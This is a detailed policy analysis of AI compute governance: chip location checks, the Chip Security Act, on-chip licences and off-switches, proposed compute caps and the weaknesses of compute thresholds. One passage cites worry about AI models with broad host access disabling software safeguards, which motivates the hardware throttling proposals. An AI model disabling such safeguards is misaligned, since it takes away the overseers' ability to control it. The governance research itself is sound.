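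CSET then compared the cost of its two remaining methods, physical inspections and pings. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it should detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. The result is less certain than the number of scenarios suggests, because they all come from one model and share whatever it leaves out. Still, if the result depended on a few assumptions favourable to pings, inspections would have come out ahead in some scenarios.

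As a rough calculation, if an overseas inspection costs $20,000, visiting each of 200 data centres twice a year costs $8 million a year and leaves each site unchecked for months at a time. Once a network of servers for checking chip locations is running, checking another thousand chips, or checking them daily instead of monthly, costs very little more. IAPS estimates that a software-only system of this kind would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. One million dollars would buy about 33 restricted chips at the average price Kondi found Chinese universities paying.

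The estimate covers the verification system but not the investigators who would act on its results. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts federal spending under the main location bill at about $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provides the money. Even the larger sum is tiny compared with the value of the chips, so cost is a weak reason to oppose location checks. Concerns about the method's security and the burden on honest owners are better reasons.

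Feldgoise says pings have serious limitations. They can't reliably distinguish one data centre from another a few miles away, so a chip could move from an approved company to an unapproved neighbour without changing its result. They also can't show who is using a chip, so if a Chinese company rents the 29,000 H100s in Malaysia, they will all pass. CSET therefore wants physical inspections to supplement pings, especially to follow up a suspicious result. It recommends that BIS start by letting companies use any method that meets all four criteria, instead of requiring pings.

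Officials could start verifying chip locations without waiting for new chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide for policymakers, Avellar selects methods that a government could put in place in about a year.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version on 15 May. Congress lists four Republicans and four Democrats as its first sponsors, including Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. The *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) opens by stating that American technology should be the foundation of the world's AI and that sharing it with allies creates goodwill.

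The original bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location check on advanced chips before export. According to CSIS, a "chip security mechanism" might be an export certificate, periodic check-ins with a server, or software that authenticates the chip. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

That August, Huizenga drafted a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the standalone bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

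The committee replaced the original text with a substitute that has longer deadlines and a clause against kill switches, which are features that let someone disable a chip remotely. The clause writes into the bill the distinction between locating a chip and controlling it. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a new version of the measure, which begins with a study, as an amendment to the next defence bill. It requires Commerce to start assessing possible mechanisms on the day the law takes effect, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the public, and to report to Congress.

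Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill, as drafted, would accept facility inspections, company attestations or pings. These methods offer very different levels of assurance. An attestation may be little more than a company's signed statement that its chips are where they should be, which a front company would readily sign. Only inspections and pings would meet CSET's criteria. Unless Commerce chooses a stricter method than attestation, the bill could add paperwork for honest exporters without helping to track smuggled chips.

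Reports differ on the committee's vote. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported on the day of the vote that members approved the bill by voice vote, which doesn't record how each member voted. The official action line, reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, gives a recorded vote of 42 to 0, as does Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The recorded count is the better evidence. Committees often hold a voice vote first and a recorded one later the same day, which might explain Bloomberg's account.

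Nobody voted against the bill, but its supporters describe it differently. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the chairman, Brian Mast, on winning an "AI Arms Race" and on the use of chips in nuclear decisions. Huizenga spoke of spreading the best security practices and said the bill had benefited from industry's comments. Moolenaar wanted to deny computing power to adversaries and to protect American jobs. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which urged members to support the bill the day before the vote, describes it as requiring chip manufacturers to use technical measures against smuggling. They could all support the same text partly because it postpones the choice of method.

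### Whether it can be done

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for American chipmakers, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster, a physicist before entering Congress, gives a different account of Nvidia's view. He told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had discussed the technical details and reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it, according to Newsroom America. This evidence is one cosponsor's memory of private meetings, and by itself would not outweigh a public statement by the industry.

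Nvidia's own product is better evidence. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. It is free and open source, and it can check a chip's integrity cryptographically, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the tool uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are in authorised places, which is close to the method the trade association doubted.

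Nvidia has also begun to require the tool. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The company says customers can use it to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits, and that it already covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of those were B200s, they would make up less than 2% of the computing power that Epoch AI counted worldwide in January.

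After this, the industry can hardly argue that location software can't be installed on a large number of chips. Its objection that the software is untested is harder to dismiss. Fleet Intelligence began as a service for owners who wanted to monitor their own machines and had no reason to deceive it, whereas a smuggler does. CSET found that inventory tools in general were not secure enough, and whether Nvidia's is an exception depends on how well its location check withstands a dishonest owner. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports that the check relies on work only on Nvidia's newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so that part of the check would not cover the H100s and H200s already in use. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin or what will happen to a company that refuses.

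Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, and that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers in the region, or it might belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The objection about context is correct, and CSET found the same limitation. But real-time tracking is more than most supporters want. A weekly check would be enough to reveal that a chip had moved to Shenzhen.

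Some sellers would accept tracking if it got their orders approved. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that new compliance rules were slowing down honest customers who had already passed screening. But he would promise to use Fleet Intelligence "by all means" if that helped customers get their chips. The Center for AI Safety describes this bargain, in which buyers give up some privacy about where their chips are and BIS allows more exports.

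Nvidia has not publicly endorsed a mandate. In its November statement, it supports a law on remote access, but on smuggling it offers only to work with Congress and the administration. Huang (2026) told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that Fleet Intelligence helps to "detect and prevent chip smuggling" but that no company can stop smuggling alone. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check on chips after delivery, as CSET would advise. Foster plans to go beyond location checks with a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU.

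## The case for chips that need permission to run, and for limits on compute

Officials can learn from a report that a training run has begun, or from a location check that a cluster is in the wrong country, but neither measure stops the run. An emergency order like those in the FRONTIER Act would stop an American company that obeys the law, but would do little about a developer abroad or the owner of smuggled chips. Supporters of on-chip licensing therefore want chips that stop working unless somebody keeps renewing their permission to run.

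Some of them also want a compute cap, a legal limit on how much compute anyone may use, because they think governments have to act before a dangerous model exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control everyone who ran it, which would take far more invasive measures than controlling training. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risk of AI escaping human control.

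Licensing and caps don't depend on each other. Licences can be used to enforce export rules even if there is no cap on compute, and inspectors can enforce a cap without new chips.

### How a licence on a chip works

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless the chip's firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls it) was up to date and the chip had a current operating licence, where the rules required one. Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, published a paper on similar features the same year. Both groups focused first on export controls. CNAS hoped that if chips stopped working for people who weren't allowed to have them, the United States could replace broad bans with narrower ones. It also wanted the Commerce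 Department to reward chipmakers who built the feature by giving them access to more export markets.

The "licence" here is a small digital file, unrelated to the export licences that BIS issues. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie 2024) sets out how a chip would use such a file.

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number and asks for a licence.
2. If the regulator approves, it makes a file containing that identity number, a serial number and an allowance of use, and signs the file with a secret key.
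3. The chip checks that the signature is genuine, that the file is for this chip, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. These checks catch forged, borrowed and reused licences.
4. The chip permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to its meter, which counts down as the chip works.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip looks for another licence. If it has none, it stops.

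The chip never has to be online, because the owner can request licences by email and load them by hand.

Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip already keeps track of them. A meter could also count arithmetic operations, memory transfers or energy, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, explain. If it counts operations, a licence for 10^21 of them on a chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 a second lasts

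10^21 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

A training run of 10^26 operations would use up 100,000 of these licences, or about three and a half for each of 29,000 chips over 100 days. If the regulator decided on day 40 to issue no more, the chips would be partway through their second licence and would stop on about day 58, with 58% of the run complete.

Shorter licences would stop the run sooner, but they are harder to administer. In the more secure version of Petrie's design, the chip records each licence by permanently altering a little of its memory, and it may have room for only tens or hundreds of these records. Over five years of constant use, a chip would need about 63 licences if each lasted 29 days, or more than 1,800 if each lasted one day. In Petrie's alternative, the chip generates a fresh request each time and the regulator signs it. Owners could also save up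 licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them, so Petrie suggests requiring them to prove they have used their old licences before they get more.

A chip without a licence can slow down instead of stopping. In RAND's version, according to Ansari, it falls back to 1% of its normal performance. The run that takes 29,000 chips 100 days would then take about 27 years. Intel already sells processors with features that customers must buy a licence to unlock. This is a useful precedent, but Intel's customers have much less reason to break the lock than a government that wants to train a forbidden model.

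Petrie's licence can't enforce a cap on the size of a training run, because the chips can't detect whether 100,000 licences are being used for one run of 10^26 operations or for 100,000 unrelated small jobs.

### Chips that apply more detailed rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are meant to solve this problem. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), which appeared on the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, requires that nobody, even an expert, be able to bypass the check without destroying the device, and that officials be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

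A three-part report commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder, followed in 2025. It describes adding a "guarantee processor" that can produce verifiable claims about what an AI chip has done and will do. According to Ansari, the guarantee processor sits in a sealed enclosure and monitors the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. It can total the operations in a training run without counting any twice. If someone breaks the seal, it erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. A regulator could use it to require approval only for runs above 10^25 operations. The last part of the report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), discusses how governments could use the technology in international agreements.

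*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which Ansari credits to Petrie, instead proposes spreading thousands of small locks across the chip. Each would check for permission separately, so breaking one wouldn't unlock the chip. Each lock would need about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against attackers who measure a lock's power use or disturb its voltage.

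In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) propose chip settings between full speed and off. They worry about AI models that have broad access to their host computers and could disable software safeguards, as well as about human attackers. They simulated an Nvidia A100 running language models and found that cutting parts of its memory system to an eighth of normal reduced performance by up to 80%. The slowdown took full effect within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a thousandth of a second.

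Their experiments cover inference only. If the same cut slowed training equally, a 100-day run would take 500 days. They leave open who or what should trigger the throttle. They also assume that nobody can alter the chip itself, an attack that licence designers have to worry about.

### How ready the parts are

Ansari's survey of April 2026 rates each part separately. "Needs research" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype.

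| Part | What exists | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | The H100 checks that its firmware is signed before it starts | Near-term for commercial security; needs research to resist a state |
| Meter | The H100 counts operations, with counters designed for debugging | Needs research |
| Off-switch | Published designs | Needs research |
| Guarantee processor | Published designs | Needs research |
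| Approval of a training run by several parties | No prototype | Speculative |

Ansari's timetable comes from CNAS's report. It allows 18 months to four years for development by leading chip companies and four more years for deployment, a total of five and a half to eight years. If the companies had started in January 2024, they would finish between mid-2029 and early 2032. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they knew of no significant progress. If the companies started at the end of 2026, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

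*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) aimed for a system that could be in use by 2027, which now looks very unlikely. The system's designers expected early versions to compromise on security. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 nobody had manufactured the guarantee processor or the embedded off-switch, or tested them against physical attack.

Delay matters because the plan depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips. Ansari estimates that this concentration could weaken enough to undermine the plan by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. If the pessimistic date is right, even a fast programme starting now would finish too late.

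Petrie's firmware version could be ready sooner. He estimated in 2024 that a company could build a proof of concept in three months and, at best, deploy the system within a year, including on chips it had already sold. A determined owner with physical access to the chips could defeat it. CNAS proposes starting with firmware on chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling, then moving to chips that show evidence of tampering to a visiting inspector, and only later aiming for chips that resist tampering altogether.

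### Four proposals for a limit

Scher and colleagues propose the strictest limit. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American reporting threshold. About 290 H100s could perform that many operations in 100 days. Developers could keep running existing models, but could use no more than 10^23 operations to train them further. For any run above 10^22 operations, inspectors from both countries would have to be on site and approve the run in writing before it started. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a facility open to monitoring.

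Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring, would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24 if run efficiently, so someone using such a cluster could break the ban only very slowly. Because on-chip controls aren't ready, the treaty relies at first on inspectors with physical access.

The limit would also weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations could achieve in a little over four years what takes 10^26 today. They would therefore ban research that makes general AI models more capable, though they say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that a cap alone might slow this research somewhat. If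 past trends continue, by 2028 half of the new algorithms that take a significant amount of compute to develop will need more than 10^24 operations, which would exceed the cap.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, would allow training runs a thousand times larger than MIRI would. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight proposals, lists his limits as 10^27 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations a second for processing speed. The speed limit equals the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s and would restrict how fast anyone can run a finished model. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre describes an international agency that would oversee both training and use. Hardware would report its computation directly to the agency, which could lower the limit to make up for better algorithms.

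In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed an emergency limit on compute. According to Windows Central, it would cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Buterin argued that a year of urgent preparation could be worth a hundred years of complacency.

A cut of this kind would affect everyone who uses AI, whereas MIRI's treaty would let people keep using today's models. The cut also wouldn't stop every large training run. After a 90% cut, a company with a million H100s would have the equivalent of 100,000, which could still complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. After a 99% cut, the same run would take about 290 days.

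Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who writes about AI risk, considered a simpler measure in the 2023 essay *We're not ready*. The US would ban training runs larger than those behind the best models of the time until there was a convincing scientific way to limit the risks. Karnofsky thought this would probably be good even with weak enforcement, no progress on an international agreement, and no attempt to slow chip production.

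Support for slowing AI development is broader than support for any of these limits. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their central request does not include a compute cap or chip licence, so signing the letter is not evidence of support for either.

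### How long, who signs, and who can start

| Proposal | How long it lasts | Who gives permission | Can one country start alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS's operating licences | While the licensing rule applies | The chipmaker or a regulator | Yes, on its own exports |
| MIRI's treaty | Until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially decades | American and Chinese inspectors, both of whom must agree | It would gain only about six months |
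| Aguirre's caps | No set end | National authorities, later joined by an international agency | Yes, starting with an American pause |
| Buterin's cut | One to two years | Three international bodies | No |
| Karnofsky's ban | Until science can limit the risks | No permission system | Yes |

The disagreement about time is mostly about how hard it is to make a very capable AI system safe. Buterin's plan makes sense if one or two years of concentrated effort would make a large difference. Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough. Some researchers hope to shorten the work by having AI systems do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem, and that systems capable enough to solve it may already be too dangerous to trust. They would plan for a long halt because governments could end it early if the problem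 turned out to be easier than expected.

Who signs the licences determines what the limit can do. Under Buterin's plan, chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Each set of signatures would work for every chip in the world, so the signers couldn't stop a rival's chips without stopping all the others. An export licence has to work differently, because it is meant to stop some owners and not others. Petrie's design can require signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds, so a thief with one regulator's key couldn't forge a licence.

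MIRI's requirement that both countries approve training runs lets each veto the other's. This makes secret favouritism difficult, but it also means a political quarrel could stop harmless work.

Whether one country should act alone depends on what it hopes to achieve. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which they see as a reason to seek a treaty. Someone who mainly wants to stop American companies from taking the greatest risks first might accept losing that lead, as Karnofsky does. On-chip licensing would also give the United States some reach abroad, because American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips and Washington could require locks on the chips they export. But other governments may refuse to buy chips that a foreign power can switch off.

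### Whether the locks would hold

A licence has to hold even if the chip's owner tries to break it, whereas security features on today's chips mainly protect the owner from outsiders. Ansari argues that the lock can be imperfect as long as breaking it would cost companies and criminals more than complying. Governments have laboratories that can open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive, and inspectors could look for damage.

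Ansari considers sabotage during design or manufacture the more serious threat from a government, since one hidden flaw could let every chip in a production run work without permission. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available protections against such sabotage, finds that none is sufficient alone, and recommends combining several. A treaty would make the problem harder, because China would need to trust locks built into American designs, and the United States would need to trust Chinese chips.

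The locks must also avoid stopping legitimate work. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms could disrupt a large cluster. If each chip wrongly stopped once in ten years, a cluster of 29,000 chips would have about eight stoppages a day. Engineers already plan for chip failures, but they would need a quick way to restart a locked chip that smugglers couldn't also use.

Supporters of a treaty may not have to wait for better chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, finds that countries could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. One scheme would install separate verification equipment in data centres and build a facility that both sides trust to check the results. According to Coinlive, Buterin accepted that a worldwide cut would be very hard to enforce, but said that nearly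 every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult.

### Chips that people already own

A lock built into next year's chips would not affect the millions already in use, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that this number grows every year the lock is delayed. They therefore value methods that work on existing chips. Petrie suggests several ways to get owners to install licensing firmware: require it by law, make it a condition of buying more chips, or make it a condition of the warranty. These would work on large companies that want Nvidia's next product, but smugglers have no warranty to lose and could keep the old firmware.

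Scher and colleagues would start by locating the chips through sales records, interviews, power data and intelligence agencies. Countries would have 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit and move it into a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues expect secure on-chip controls to take another two to five years to develop. After that, they think engineers could fit them to existing chips in one to two years, provided officials were already tracking the chips.

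They reject the argument that old chips will soon be too small a share of the total to matter, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips remain. If 2% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in January 2026 escaped the search, 300,000 would remain. That would be enough for ten runs of 10^26 operations in 100 days if one owner could gather them.

The low cap makes the search harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. A run of 10^24 operations in 100 days takes only about 290 H100s, so their treaty would forbid some runs that they aren't confident anyone could detect from outside. They rely on whistleblowers, inspections and interviews with researchers to find those. A cap of 10^27 would be much easier to enforce, because exceeding it in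 100 days takes about 290,000 H100s, but it would permit much more capable models.

### The stockpile that a pause could leave behind

Some people who worry about AI risk oppose a pause because they think ending it could be more dangerous than steady progress. During the pause, companies would keep buying better chips to run existing models. When it ended, developers could use all that hardware for training at once, and capabilities might jump before anyone had learned to handle the intermediate steps. Writers on AI call this a hardware overhang.

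The jump after a pause could be large. If the compute available for the biggest runs kept growing 3.3 times a year, the rate in Stanford HAI's report, it would be about 11 times greater after two years. If algorithms also kept improving threefold each year, the combined gain would be nearly a hundredfold. Buterin's plan would add a further jump, because owners would keep the chips it had slowed down. Restoring them all to full speed at once would multiply the world's usable compute by 10 to 100.

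In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for similar jumps in the history of technology. He concluded that there were none, though land speed records and the US Navy between the world wars partly fit the pattern. The history is mildly reassuring, but AI may differ from these cases. A halted technology usually attracts little investment, whereas demand for running existing models would keep money flowing into AI chips during a pause in training.

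A pause would also reduce the stockpile somewhat. Companies would have less reason to build enormous training clusters if they couldn't use them, though demand for inference would continue. MIRI's proposed ban on research would also slow improvement in algorithms, and its monitoring of chip factories would let governments see how much hardware was accumulating.

The size of the jump also depends on how the pause ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists ways a ceiling on training compute could disappear suddenly, such as a law expiring or a government changing its mind. Governments that planned the ending could raise the limit in steps. A cap that started at 10^26 operations and rose by a factor of 3.3 each year would restore the old rate of growth without releasing the stockpile all at once. On-chip licences would make this easier to enforce, because regulators could gradually increase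 the allowances they issue.

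## Whether training compute still picks out the dangerous models

A cap on training compute prevents a dangerous model only if building that model takes more compute than the cap allows. The other policies depend less on this link between compute and danger, and their supporters disagree about how strong it is.

A compute threshold can catch a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Under a reporting duty, catching a harmless model means some paperwork for its developer, so compute can be a rough sign of danger, provided most of the worrying models fall above the threshold. Under a cap, catching a harmless model stops anyone from building a useful one, and missing a dangerous model leaves it legal to build, so compute has to match danger closely. Chip denial requires only that more compute helps a rival, whether the rival trains one large model or runs a million copies of a small one, so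 it doesn't need a line between safe and dangerous models.

### Smaller runs, better models

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) made the early case against thresholds. Hooker, who then ran the AI company Cohere's research lab, called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". On one public leaderboard, the best score by a model with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older Falcon 180B, which had 180 billion.

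These comparisons use parameter counts, but the laws are written in terms of operations. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters as the small Llama, but its developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion. By the 6 × P × D rule, training took 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama, a fivefold difference. Hooker's point still holds because the worse model used more compute, but comparing parameters overstates the gap.

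Better algorithms explain much of this progress. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes C operations today drops below a threshold L after

t = ln(C / L) / ln r years.

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls to a third each year, then in about 2.1 years developers could match a model that takes 10^27 operations today using fewer than 10^26. If better algorithms instead double the value of each operation every nine months, as an estimate cited in LawAI's article has it, this would take about 2.5 years.

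The largest training runs would also grow in the meantime. At 3.3 times a year, a leading developer that started at 10^27 operations would be using about 1.2 × 10^28 by the time other developers' runs fell below the threshold, so those developers' models would be well behind the best. That gap is not reassuring if the worry is that a model can talk a novice through making a pathogen, because the ability is just as dangerous when better models exist elsewhere. It is more reassuring if the worry is that nobody knows what the next and largest model will be able to do, since the biggest runs are still the ones to watch.

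Small developers may also catch up more slowly than the average rate implies, because many improvements help large runs more than small ones, as Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). In Davidson's invented example, a new design makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. This difference would protect a very low cap better than a high threshold, because runs just below 10^26 are large enough to get most of the benefit.

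### Compute spent outside the main training run

Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by using more compute each time they run it. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts and a program can check the answers. With 30 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. Answering then takes thirty times as much compute, but the training compute stays the same. If later improvements are equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, as Heim and Koessler accept, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

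*Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing threshold laws and finds that they all base their duties on training compute alone. Lawmakers can't easily fix this by counting inference compute too, because a popular chatbot uses enormous amounts of it on recipes and homework. The total would measure the chatbot's popularity more than its danger.

Reinforcement learning is easier to include. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to success. It used to be a small addition to pre-training, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that both it and compute at inference have grown in relative importance. A law that counts only pre-training would therefore miss more training compute than it would have in 2023. The EU's rule and the FRONTIER Act both count later training, though the bill counts it only as a "subsequent substantial modification",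 according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Officials would have 180 days to write criteria for what is substantial, and they would have to be careful because a developer could split its later training into many modifications that each looked minor.

Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer can train a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how the student can come close to the teacher's abilities while staying below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Whether it stays below depends partly on what the law counts. The European Commission includes the compute the teacher uses to generate training data. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^24 operations. If a teacher with a trillion parameters generated one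 trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, that adds 2 × 10^24, and the total is still only half the threshold. If the teacher generated all 17 trillion, that adds 3.4 × 10^25, which puts the student well above the threshold.

Someone has to train the teacher model first, and that training run may cross the compute threshold and give officials some warning. But someone else in another country may then train the student model on answers they collected by asking the teacher questions.

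The 2023 executive order's lower compute threshold for biological models could cover both too much and too little. Hooker reports that xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold but did not appear much riskier than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data under half of the training data, and Hooker names two models that can handle biological sequences but would probably not have counted as biological.

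Hooker also objects that the thresholds ignore harms from models already in use, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, which occur even in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. This is a disagreement about which harms the laws should address, since most supporters of thresholds are trying to prevent catastrophes. A rule about leaked data would need a different trigger.

### Filters and movable lines

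Defenders of thresholds concede most of the technical points. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, advises against using training compute alone. Like LawAI's article, it concludes that compute thresholds may work best as a first filter.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), written by pause campaigners, also calls compute an indirect proxy, although it proposes a stricter rule. It argues that tests cannot be the main trigger because nobody can test for a danger nobody has thought of. It would let regulators revise the threshold quickly and use test results to set it. The possibility of unforeseen dangers is a good reason to distrust tests, but it doesn't make compute a better indicator of danger. The threshold for a pause would still have to be low enough to allow for a large error, so the pause would stop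 many harmless projects.

Lawmakers could change the threshold's unit as well as its number. One option is "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the quality of the algorithms. Heim and Koessler consider it highly promising. If algorithms improved threefold each year, a run of 10^26 operations two years from now would count as 9 × 10^26 of today's. The adjustment would keep the threshold from becoming outdated as algorithms improve, but officials would need to estimate how efficient each developer's algorithms are, and developers keep their best methods secret. These estimates would be much easier to dispute than a plain count of operations.

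Hooker would replace fixed compute thresholds with one set at a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile keeps the regulator's workload steady and picks out the newest and largest models. It would do little about a dangerous ability that needs less compute over time, because the threshold would rise as leading models used more.

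### What outsiders can count

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and could not rule out another 22. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, had numerical estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI labelled the Claude figure speculative. It rated only nine of the 33 models' estimates high-precision.

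When developers published enough details, Epoch AI calculated training compute from the model or the hardware. For many other models, it estimated compute from test scores, using models whose compute it knew. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method overestimated the compute of DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient model, by a factor of 4.6.

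Among ordinary language models of similar efficiency, scores and training compute were related closely enough for Epoch AI to roughly estimate one from the other. But it didn't use the method on "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores also depend on heavy compute at inference. Most leading models now reason this way, so the link between scores and training compute may be weakest for the models regulators care about most.

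Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It extrapolated the compute used in the largest training run and the number of notable models, then sampled each model's compute based on the historical spread.

| Scenario | Start of 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | about 10 | 61 |
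| Median: past trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads | about 80 | 528 |

Regulators have reason to raise the threshold as the number of models grows, but also to lower it as algorithms improve. They can't do both with a single number, which is another reason to use compute only for duties light enough to impose on hundreds of models.

A recent disclosure from Anthropic suggests that fewer models may exceed 10^26 operations than the median projection. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the company said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations, and in many cases considerably less, including reinforcement learning and other later training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic was describing most of its models, including some that "pushed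 the frontier of capabilities", and that its Mythos and Fable models could still have used more.

This is a serious problem for the American threshold. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all set it at 10^26, so some of the models that advanced the field this year would not have needed a release report. The EU's threshold, ten times lower, probably still covers most of them. Anthropic's disclosure also weakens a common defence of thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That may still be true of the very best models, but a ranking by compute doesn't help a regulator whose fixed threshold is above several of the leading models.

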